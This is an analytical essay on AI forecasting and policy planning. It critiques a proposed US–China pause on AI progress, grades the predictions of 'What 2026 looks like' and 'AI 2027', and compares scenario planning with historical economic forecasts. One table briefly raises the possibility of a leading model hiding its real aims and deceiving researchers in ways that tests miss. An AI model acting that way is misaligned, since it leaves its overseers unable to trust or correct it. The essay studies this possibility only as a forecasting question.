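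In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson gives a reason to think that a failed deal would be more dangerous than the present race. The deal pauses progress in AI software from about 2030, but the world keeps building computers. It has about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. So if the deal broke down in 2033, a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day.

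Kokotajlo answers that governments would destroy the new data centres if the deal failed, which is how the plan would make progress reversible. By Davidson's figures, governments would have to destroy nearly all of them.

| Year of breakdown | Share of all computing power destroyed | Computing power left, compared with 2030 | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | None | 100 times | 2 weeks |
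| 2033 | 90% | 10 times | 10 weeks |
| 2033 | 99% | The same | 1 year |
| 2040 | None | 10,000 times | Half a day |
| 2040 | 99% | 100 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 99.99% | The same | 1 year |

By 2040 most of the economy would also be running on those machines, so the threat would be much harder to carry out. Friedman adds that valuable targets within a rival's reach can tempt it to strike first, or to strike after a false alarm. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts could easily disagree about whether a secret project had begun to build superintelligence. Nobody can destroy what researchers have learned, either. The plan calls for limiting progress in algorithms for this reason, but Forethought warns that a backlog of possible software improvements would build up as well.

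Krier has a different worry about the plan's durability. He thinks it fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error, which is how societies usually solve problems. The authors reply that the plan leaves more room for trial and error, because ten extra years would give companies and regulators far more time to experiment. They also reject his comparison with pausing at the level of GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, because they want to pause only when AI is about as capable as people can safely control.

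They are talking about different kinds of experiments. A longer delay allows more experiments with AI, but the agreement itself is one large experiment that would be hard for the two countries to undo. The plan also leaves open how governments would decide which research to ban, except that they would bargain case by case. This gives it some of the flexibility Krier wants, but a government would be putting much of its economy within a rival's reach without knowing how the two would settle their first serious quarrel.

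*AI 2040* ends with people handing many decisions to superintelligent AI. For that outcome to last, the AI must have good judgement about questions that people haven't settled themselves. In an online discussion of the scenario, one of its authors conceded that such AI may be very difficult to make and might not arise by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The delay in the scenario gives people time to work on the problem, but the happy ending assumes that someone solves it.

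### Turning the disputes into forecasts

Some of these arguments will go on until 2040 unless people agree on earlier evidence. In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to find it. Planners write several scenarios, then ask forecasters short-term questions whose answers would show which one the world is moving towards. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has developed a related method called conditional trees. Experts look for the near-term events that would most change their estimate of a distant outcome, then estimate that outcome with and without each event.

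The disputes over Plan A differ in how much such questions could do.

| Dispute | A question with a date | What the answer could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Can the physical economy grow by 80 per cent a year? | Will the world's output of industrial robots at least double in both 2028 and 2029? | A good deal, since the story needs machines that multiply quickly |
| Would the two governments accept a bargain? | Will either let the other's inspectors into a commercial data centre by the end of 2028? | A good deal if yes, less if no, because a crisis could change their minds |
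| Can inspectors detect cheating? | Will a monitoring device survive a year of attacks by independent testers by the end of 2028? | The technical part, but not whether governments would install it |
| Would AI hide its real aims? | Will researchers find a leading model deceiving them in a way that earlier tests missed? | Only a yes would settle much, because successful deception leaves no evidence |
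| Is the extra state power acceptable? | None | Very little, since people can agree on the facts and still weigh freedom and safety differently |

A useful question has an answer that would be surprising in some futures and expected in others. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a deal by 2030 at 10 per cent. She thinks data-centre inspections by the end of 2028 are 60 per cent likely if a deal is coming and 5 per cent likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, her estimate of a deal should rise to 57 per cent if the inspections happen and fall to about 4 per cent if they don't.

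She would learn much less from a question about whether the two presidents will issue another joint statement on AI safety. She might put the probability of a statement at 95 per cent if a deal is coming and 70 per cent if it isn't. A statement would then raise her estimate of the chance of a deal only from 10 to 13 per cent, even though it might get more attention in the news than a first inspection.

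Buterin suggests making such questions part of a political bargain. People who disagree about AI would settle in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an exceptionally severe pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Both sides could accept this because each expects to be right about whether the triggers will occur. Mowshowitz, who quotes the proposal, likes it in theory but asks who would make the agreement and who would honour it, since people have a long history of ignoring red lines once they reach them. Waiting for such severe triggers might also leave governments no time to negotiate if AI can go from expert level to superintelligence in months.

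Conditional forecasts can also mislead anyone who treats them as measures of a policy's effect. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a deal would halve the chance of catastrophe either way, from 80 to 40 per cent if alignment is hard and from 10 to 5 per cent if it's easy. But governments are more likely to sign when AI has already frightened them, so suppose they sign in 30 per cent of the futures where alignment is hard and in 2 per cent of those where it's easy.

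A perfectly accurate forecaster would then put the chance of catastrophe at 38 per cent if there is a deal and 39 per cent if there isn't. The deal looks almost useless because nearly all the futures with a deal are ones where AI was dangerous to begin with. To see the deal's effect, she would have to forecast the hard case and the easy case separately. Anyone who asks whether governments will sign should therefore also ask how dangerous AI will already look when they do.

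## Which approach has predicted better?

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked, as can many older ones about technology and the economy. A fair comparison of the two approaches would need forecasts with dates, because a forecast without a deadline can never be proved wrong. It would also need a baseline, such as what other informed people expected at the time. Outsiders would have to grade the forecasts, and they would have to count forgotten failures as well as famous successes. Almost no study meets all four conditions.

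A forecaster's score can differ by a factor of two depending on who grades the predictions. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil rated 86 per cent of his 1990s predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong later rated a little over 40 per cent of his predictions for the same year as true or mostly true.

Leaving out failures can mislead just as badly. If ten people each write a detailed story, and each has a 10 per cent chance of looking prophetic a few years later, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. Readers will mostly hear about that one. *2025 in AI predictions* avoids this by collecting many people's forecasts and keeping the misses. These include one forecaster's 60 per cent chance that an AI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025, and another's offer to bet up to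 $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year.

### How the story written in 2021 turned out

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* gives dates for its predictions, and someone else has graded it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) identifies 35 claims about 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Claims | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
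| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's own totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, which is a mistake in addition.)

In Kokotajlo's story, 54 per cent of the claims were right and 20 per cent were wrong. That is impressive, since he never expected every detail to come true. But the share that was fully right fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024, three years after he wrote the story.

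The grader scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it) for difficulty. Every claim that turned out wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Correctness averaged 1.43, although the counts in the table give 1.34. Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, so the grader calls the comparison somewhat unfair. A better baseline would be what other AI researchers expected in August 2021. The difficulty scores are a rough substitute for this, but by 2025 it was hard to remember how strange a claim had seemed before ChatGPT.

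The grading also took only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. It was not fully independent, because the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who had helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*. A fair test of the method would also grade the other stories from the AI Impacts workshops.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo. Sorting some of the story's main claims by subject shows which subjects it predicted well.

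| Subject | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | By 2025, developers improve AI by letting it work longer before it answers | They did |
| Technical | Training on games such as Diplomacy produces AI agents | Agents arrived, but from training on maths, coding and web research |
| Economic | In 2023, revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year | It was |
| Economic | In 2024, new factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse and the factories were late |
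| Political | The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| Political | AI propaganda surges, and liberals and conservatives end up on separate technology by 2026 | They didn't separate, and any surge was much smaller than he feared |

The grader's impression was that technical claims were more accurate than claims about society. Kokotajlo's explanation of his worst political miss suggests why. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation policies to favour the left. He assumed they would continue, AI would make them better at it, and conservatives would leave. Instead the companies largely stopped, and some switched sides. He had extrapolated a political mood as he had extrapolated the size of AI models, but political moods can reverse within a few years.

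He hasn't entirely given up the propaganda claim, because he thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. That may be true, but it would make the claim impossible to grade. He made his successful predictions by reasoning step by step about what developers would do with the technology they already had, though he says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

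### *AI 2027*, at about three-quarters speed

The main grades for *AI 2027* come from the people who wrote it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, on the quantitative measures, the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
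| Annualised revenue of the leading company at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The test score started at 72 per cent and rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

The team got 65 per cent by averaging within each category first and then across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average over all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. For AI's time horizon, progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph it had published, which contained an error. The second figure is fairer for grading, since readers saw the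 published graph.

The team also judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace, including one that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. It admits that some were easy. Its description of how companies train models to follow a written list of principles was already true when the story came out.

Other forecasters' predictions in a survey about AI progress in 2025 provide a partial baseline. They predicted a score of 88 per cent on the same software test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about the test, but its revenue forecast was more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later.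 But someone may expect human-level AI later because she thinks test scores mean little, in which case an error in her score prediction is almost no evidence about whether her date is right.

It is also unclear what pace would count as a success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means events should move more slowly about four times out of five. But Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. Progress at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace is unsurprising if the scenario was meant to be fast, but a moderate miss if it was a median forecast.

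In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, using 75 as a working figure (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had also stopped counting the old test scores, where progress had been slow, and some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. This makes it hard to tell how much of the rise reflects faster progress.

The political predictions were again the weakest. In the story, China's government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this had not happened by August. American companies' security was also below the level in the story, and the largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The team now wonders whether it chose a poor survey to measure public concern. That may be right, but forecasters who reconsider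 a measure only after their prediction misses will tend to judge themselves too favourably. Two technical claims about China held up better. Its best models were about four months behind America's, compared with six in the story, and the story's estimate that China had 12 per cent of the world's computing power still seemed reasonable.

### The revision of November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in a report on 5 November that research at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the world five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. They all now expected that an AI able to replace a company's best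 human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was under 4 per cent in even the team's most aggressive model. If METR is right, the story written in early 2025 was closer to the truth on this point than the more careful model its authors built afterwards. In August, the related measure of how much AI speeds up research had been far behind what the story predicted. One of the story's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the measure's starting value. Whether the scenario looked slow or fast therefore depended on one quantity that nobody can measure well.

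METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3, the same reasoning puts AI's own contribution at only about 1.2. Outsiders can't check the calculation because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

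Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at nearly every mental task before 2028. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI research will speed up, but think that AI will still lack data from other fields. METR's report has no evidence on whether it will. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

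Before this, the team's forecasts had moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. Forecasters should revise their estimates when evidence arrives, but an estimate that moves by two years in less than one is a poor basis for planning around a particular year.

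### Lists of inventions

In 1967, Kahn and Wiener's book *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright graded the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but in every other field fewer than half were. Albright attributed the difference to the steady trends in computing, which forecasters could extend. The list was separate from the book's scenarios, so its accuracy reflects judgement about single inventions more than skill at writing scenarios.

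Arb Research, a consultancy, graded predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, using the scale later used to grade *What 2026 looks like*. Excluding ambiguous cases, about 45 per cent of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions were right, compared with about a quarter of Heinlein's. So writing detailed stories for a living did not reliably make someone a good or bad forecaster.

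The programmer Dan Luu asked in 2022 which methods the better futurists had used. He graded strictly and judged 7 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions correct, though he checked a different selection from Armstrong's volunteers. The people with poor records had mostly extended exponential curves too far or applied one big idea to everything. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote about his own industry, got about half right. Caplan, Hanson's critic, had a perfect record, mostly because he bet against other people's dramatic predictions.

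Caplan's method of always betting on continuity can work well for decades and still miss the dramatic change that matters most. In early 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, that no AI would get top marks on at least five of six of his economics exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one within a few months, and Caplan said he expected to lose.

### Malthus, Keynes and *The Limits to Growth*

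Analyses of forces need to be graded differently from scenarios, because they often get the direction of a change right but its size or date wrong.

Malthus argued in 1798 that population can double every 25 years, while food production can at best grow by a fixed amount in the same time. Starting from seven million people in Britain, he calculated that a century of doubling would produce 112 million people, with enough food for only 35 million. Britain had about 37 million people in 1901, close to the number he thought could be fed, but his reasoning was wrong. People ate much better than in 1798, partly because ships brought grain from abroad, and they had begun to have smaller families even as they grew richer. His theory fits the centuries before 1798 far better than the centuries since.

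In 1930, during the Depression, John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Output per person in both the United States and Britain has since risen roughly fivefold, so he was right well before his deadline, even though he had wrongly assumed no important wars or increase in population. He also expected people to work about 15 hours a week. Working hours have fallen, but full-time employees still work more than twice that. Keynes predicted growth by compounding a modest rate, but his prediction about working hours depended on a guess about what people would want once they were rich.

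*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and resources. In its standard run, the economy grows until resources become scarce and then collapses during the twenty-first century. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data had followed this run quite closely. Graya Herrington's 2021 comparison found the best fit with two other runs, one with twice as many resources and one with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both, but only the first ends in a clear collapse. These runs differ little before about 2020, so a good fit up to then doesn't show which is right. The model correctly predicted decades of growth, but many simpler methods would have too. Its distinctive prediction, that growth will end, is only now becoming testable.

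Some forecasts about AI itself can also now be checked. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain to estimate when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. Her median estimate was about 2050. Scott Alexander's later review, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that her model was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But the model assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. The model identified the main forces correctly, but this error was enough to throw off its date. Cotra had said that she was least certain about this rate.

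In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing and algorithms to predict AGI by 2027. A 2026 scorecard, also called *Situational Awareness*, rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The technical trends mostly held. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, which matters a great deal to his argument about rivalry between countries. The scorecard also found that, as of spring 2026, AI revenue was lower than he had predicted.

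| Analysis | Direction | Size or date |
|---|---|---|
| Malthus on food and population | Wrong for the century after he wrote | Close to the actual population, for the wrong reasons |
| Keynes on income | Right | Right |
| Keynes on working hours | Right | Far too large a fall |
| *The Limits to Growth* on collapse | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Cotra on computing and AI | Right so far | Algorithms improved much faster than she assumed |

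These five claims are famous and were not randomly sampled from the economic arguments of the past two centuries, so their hit rate isn't comparable to Kokotajlo's 54 per cent.

### Studies that compare methods

In 2013, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published a broader comparison of past technology forecasts, looking for features that went with accuracy. Of nine features, only the method and how far ahead the forecast was made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate. Asking experts produced the largest share of forecasts that eventually came true, which suggests that experts are better at judging whether something will happen than when. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, much as Albright had found.

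Kokotajlo's record fits this pattern, since he did best where he could extend a trend or reason about the next technical step. But the study compared forecasts of particular technologies, and a scenario writer may use trends, experts and war games in one story. So we can't conclude from the study whether a story about a whole society would be more accurate than an economic argument about it.

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy studied how well people forecast ten or more years ahead, and found it very hard to learn much from the record. Most old forecasts were too vague to grade or came without probabilities. Graders could rarely tell how difficult a question had been, or whether a forecast was a serious estimate or an attempt to start a conversation. A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues avoided some of these problems because its experts had given probabilities, in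 1988 and 1997, for events up to 25 years later. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So long-range forecasting skill is possible, at least on some subjects that change slowly.

### From three years ahead to thirty

No forecast about a society decades after transformative AI can be checked yet, whether it comes from a story or an argument. The graded part of *What 2026 looks like* covers about three years, and the graded part of *AI 2027* covers less than two. Both periods come before the changes that matter most. Kokotajlo told Collier that his success with the earlier story should raise people's trust in him by an amount "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers less time but more technological change, including completely new kinds of AI.

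His record is a good reason to take him seriously about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. It is a much weaker reason to believe the account in *AI 2040* of how Americans will live on dividends in the late 2030s, because that depends on laws and treaties, which he has predicted less well, and on what happens in the many years before then.

Longer forecasts have done best when they extended steady trends, but transformative AI would break many of those trends. Keynes could rely on compound growth because the economy of 1980 worked in roughly the same way as the economy of 1930. Malthus is probably the closer precedent, since he relied on a pattern that had held for centuries and published just as industry was ending it. Today's models of wages and capital could fail in the same way if AI systems come to own property or change what people want. Many of their assumptions are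 explicit, so we could notice when one stops holding. A change like the shift to smaller families, which Malthus did not expect, would be harder to notice because it came from millions of private decisions that no law or invention required.

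## Which approach is more useful for planning?

Nobody can yet forecast life decades after transformative AI with much accuracy, but governments are already making decisions that will still matter then. Planning is easier than forecasting in one respect, because a planner only has to know which available option would do best, and the same option may do well in very different futures.

Even a wrong forecast can improve a plan. Suppose officials at a welfare ministry read a scenario in which AI puts two million people out of work in 2029. They check how quickly they could pay everyone and find that their computers can process only 50,000 new claims a month, so some people would wait more than three years. They order a better system. The layoffs come in 2033 instead, because of a banking crisis. The scenario had the wrong year and the wrong cause, but the ministry can now pay people on time.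 The officials would have wasted their money if they had bought something useful only in 2029.

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI policy, recommends choosing policies by how well they would work in several plausible futures, because forecasts about AI are unreliable. It cites a tournament in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity's survival. At the end, the specialists still thought extinction from AI was much more likely than the forecasters did, so governments have to plan without an agreed forecast.

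### One policy for three futures

A hypothetical government wants to protect people whose jobs AI may take. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI changes work gradually and new jobs appear, a 20 per cent chance that AI progress stalls, and a 30 per cent chance that AI takes over most paid work within a few years. The scores below are invented and show how well each policy would serve people, from 0 to 100.

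| Policy | Gradual change (50%) | AI stalls (20%) | Rapid replacement (30%) | Average | Largest gap to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain workers for new jobs | 90 | 70 | 10 | 62 | 80 |
| Pay everyone a large dividend now | 40 | 20 | 90 | 51 | 50 |
| Pass a law that starts payments if employment falls sharply | 70 | 60 | 70 | 68 | 20 |

Retraining is the best policy in the most likely future, but nearly useless if there are no jobs to train for. The immediate dividend works very well in that case but is an expensive mistake in the other two. Automatic payments are never the best policy, but they score at least 60 in all three futures and are always within 20 points of the best.

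Automatic payments also have the highest average, although this depends on the probabilities. If the other two futures keep their relative odds, retraining has the highest average when the chance of rapid replacement is below 22 per cent, automatic payments when it is between 22 and 62 per cent, and the dividend when it is above 62 per cent. Two forecasters who put the chance at 25 and 60 per cent could therefore recommend the same policy. Better forecasts would help this government only if its advisers' estimates were on different sides of one of the thresholds.

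Scenarios can supply the columns of such a table, but the scores have to come from an analysis of forces. The score of 70 for automatic payments under rapid replacement depends on the government continuing to pay people whose work and taxes it no longer needs, and Drago and Laine give reasons to doubt that it would. If the true score is 20, the policy's average falls from 68 to 53, retraining has the highest average, and no policy does tolerably well in all three futures. The government would then have to look for a fourth policy, such as giving people assets that are hard to take back.

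Planners also have to consider some uncertainties together, because the value of a policy can depend on how they combine. Convergence Analysis describes a grid that combines three possible dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. A policy that delays AGI could save everyone if safety is hard, but might only postpone cures and higher incomes if it is easy.

But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Hua and Belfield chose five factors for a study of European competition law, which gave 486 combinations, so they judged the law against each factor separately. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 factors, which gave more than 15 million combinations, and used a survey of experts to find four scenarios. The survey made the work possible, but it also made the scenarios depend on expert forecasts, which planners use scenarios to avoid.

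### What happens when people plan with scenarios?

Most evidence for scenario planning consists of success stories, which *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls extremely weak from a scientific standpoint. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes one such story, in which a scenario led managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops. The managers might have invested anyway, and companies rarely publicise scenarios that led them to waste money.

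Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied people who make such decisions for a living. Three American transport agencies invited experts, including company heads and government planners, to assess investments such as roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. At the first two workshops, the experts gave their advice before seeing any scenario. They then spent the morning on one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation, and gave their advice again. In the afternoon they heard how other groups had judged the same investments in other scenarios, and gave their advice a third time.

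At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, the experts changed 71 per cent of their judgements after working with one scenario. The changes tended to match how the group had voted on each investment in its scenario. When a group had voted an investment useful, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about it became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. When a group had voted an investment wasteful, 69 per cent of the changed judgements about it became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall.

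This should worry anyone who plans with a single scenario. The questionnaire asked the experts for advice about the next 30 years, whatever happened. Because the scenarios were assigned at random, the experts learned nothing from them about which future was likelier. Some of the changes may still have been sensible, because reading a scenario can help an expert see a use for a railway that they hadn't considered. But a colleague assigned a different scenario would have noticed different uses and moved towards different investments.

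Working with several scenarios barely changed the average confidence of the experts at the port. It was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent afterwards, even though they had changed more than two-thirds of their judgements. One earlier experiment with students found that scenarios reduced confidence, while another found that they increased it.

Scenarios made experts more willing to keep their options open. At the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four strategies for funding different kinds of infrastructure. After they had considered several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, paying for specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20 to 34 per cent.

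The workshops had no control group, so discussion with colleagues, or answering the same questions again, may have caused some of these changes. The experts also weren't accountable for their recommendations. Flexibility has a drawback too, since a government that sets aside money for future railways has to wait longer for its first train. It would take decades to learn whether the experts' later advice was better than their original recommendations.

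*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) compared scenario planning with other tools in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. It examined framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as preferring a plan that "saves 400 of 1,000 jobs" to one that "loses 600 of 1,000 jobs". Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. According to Phadnis and colleagues, however, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People may feel better about a decision after an elaborate exercise even if the decision is no better, so the finding about framing is more convincing.

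In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), players in a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that had worked before. Those who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy. If governments behave the same way, those that handled earlier technologies best may be the slowest to accept that AI is different. But switching was always the better choice in the game, so we don't know whether imagining other futures would also lead people to give up a strategy that still worked.

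The people who run an exercise can influence its results too. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports that giving participants true but one-sided information about business conditions could dramatically change the scenarios they wrote. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016) found that participants relied more on intuition afterwards, though it covered only four companies and also lacked a control group. Relying on intuition might help with problems that have no precedent, but it could make people easier to persuade with a good story. A ministry that plans with scenarios would be wise to have people with opposing views prepare the briefing material.

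### Testing one plan by writing its future

A government that compares policies across several futures may still end up with a policy that makes no sense in detail. In October 2025, AI Futures Project proposed a way to check for this, called scenario scrutiny. Someone has to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what would happen next and whether anyone would gain by acting differently.

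| Weakness | Example | What the writer has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| It appeals to values and has little other content | Countries should develop AGI together, democratically | Who would vote, and on what |
| It relies on a bad analogy | Governments should retrain workers, as they did after earlier inventions | Which jobs AI couldn't soon do as well |
| It ignores what comes next | The United States should beat China to AGI | What it would do with a one-year lead |
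| It assumes that people ignore their incentives | Countries should sign a safety agreement | Why none of them would look for a way out |
| Its parts don't fit together | The United States and China should agree to pause | How they would check on each other without the necessary technology |
| It misses the main problem | The law should make AI companies liable for harm | How this would help if two companies were racing and one couldn't trust its own AI |

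While writing the story that became *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before AI outperformed the best human programmers. The team then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. So it added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology. This also changed what the team thought governments should do first in reality.

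An engineer working backwards from a signed agreement would probably have noticed the same gap, so a story isn't the only way to find one. But dates make such a gap harder to overlook. If inspectors need a device in 2029 and it takes three years to develop, somebody has to start by 2026.

AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have two drawbacks besides the dangers of arguing over minor details and fixating on one future. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, so a busy official needs the list as well. Writing one can also make people more confident while they remain confused about the parts they glossed over. To guard against fixation, AI Futures Project wants policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

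AI Futures Project distinguishes scenario scrutiny, which tests and improves a single plan, from scenario planning, which explores a range of possibilities and prepares for different contingencies. All three of the imaginary government's policies could pass scrutiny, because each does well in at least one future, so the test can't be used to choose between them. AI Futures Project treats passing as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a construction firm must submit when bidding for a contract.

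A policy's supporters may also disagree with its critics about which future is plausible. Someone who mainly worries about criminals misusing AI could write a believable story in which liability works, because courts still exist to enforce it. AI Futures Project accepts this, but suspects that many people who recommend liability actually have a race between companies in mind. For a policy that nobody expects to solve the whole problem, the group suggests finding a future where the policy matters and asking how much the writer had to change the most likely story to reach it.

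One reader objected to the assumption that people follow their incentives. He thought a personal insult from Xi Jinping on television could greatly change American policy while hardly affecting either country's interests. AI Futures Project answers that leaders may act against their interests, but that a writer who relies on this should give the reason. This works for a stubborn leader whose habits are well known but is less helpful for an impulsive one. A plan that has to work under impulsive leaders needs testing against several versions of their behaviour.

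### Choosing a direction instead of a destination

Scenario scrutiny requires a detailed description of a future, but a planner may not know enough about technology or values to write one. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) proposes a "vector field", a mathematical term for a space with an arrow attached to every point. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows how someone who holds that position should change their priorities because of superintelligence.

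Bostrom and colleagues first identify what would be distinctive about making policy in a world with superintelligent AI, and use this to work out which considerations deserve more weight than they get in other areas of policy. They sort these considerations into efficiency, allocation, population and process. For example, allocation concerns who receives the benefits, and population includes questions about how many digital minds people may create and how they must treat them.

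For example, a universal income of $40,000 a year for eight billion people would cost $320 trillion, almost three times what the world now produces in a year. If superintelligence made the economy a thousand times larger, the same income would take about 0.3 per cent of output. A conservative who opposes it because of its cost would have less reason to, and a socialist who already supports it could ask for more. They might never agree on an amount, but both would move toward a larger payment.

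The approach lets people act together without first agreeing on an ideal society. But the quality of its advice depends on its list of considerations. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary on LessWrong, points out that Bostrom and colleagues repeatedly call their list incomplete without indicating how much of what matters they think it covers. A missing consideration could change which direction the approach recommends, as well as how strongly it recommends it.

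The philosopher William MacAskill gives planners something closer to a target. In an essay for Forethought, he uses the word "viatopia" for an intermediate stage in which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He suggests that such a society would plausibly have very little risk of extinction or permanent ruin, room for many moral views, many futures still open to it, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. He argues that without some positive vision, markets and rivalry between countries will determine where society ends up.

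Planners can make some of these conditions precise without imagining daily life. Convergence Analysis points out that a constant 1 per cent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent. So a society on a good path needs the yearly risk to keep falling, and a government could use this condition to judge a policy today.

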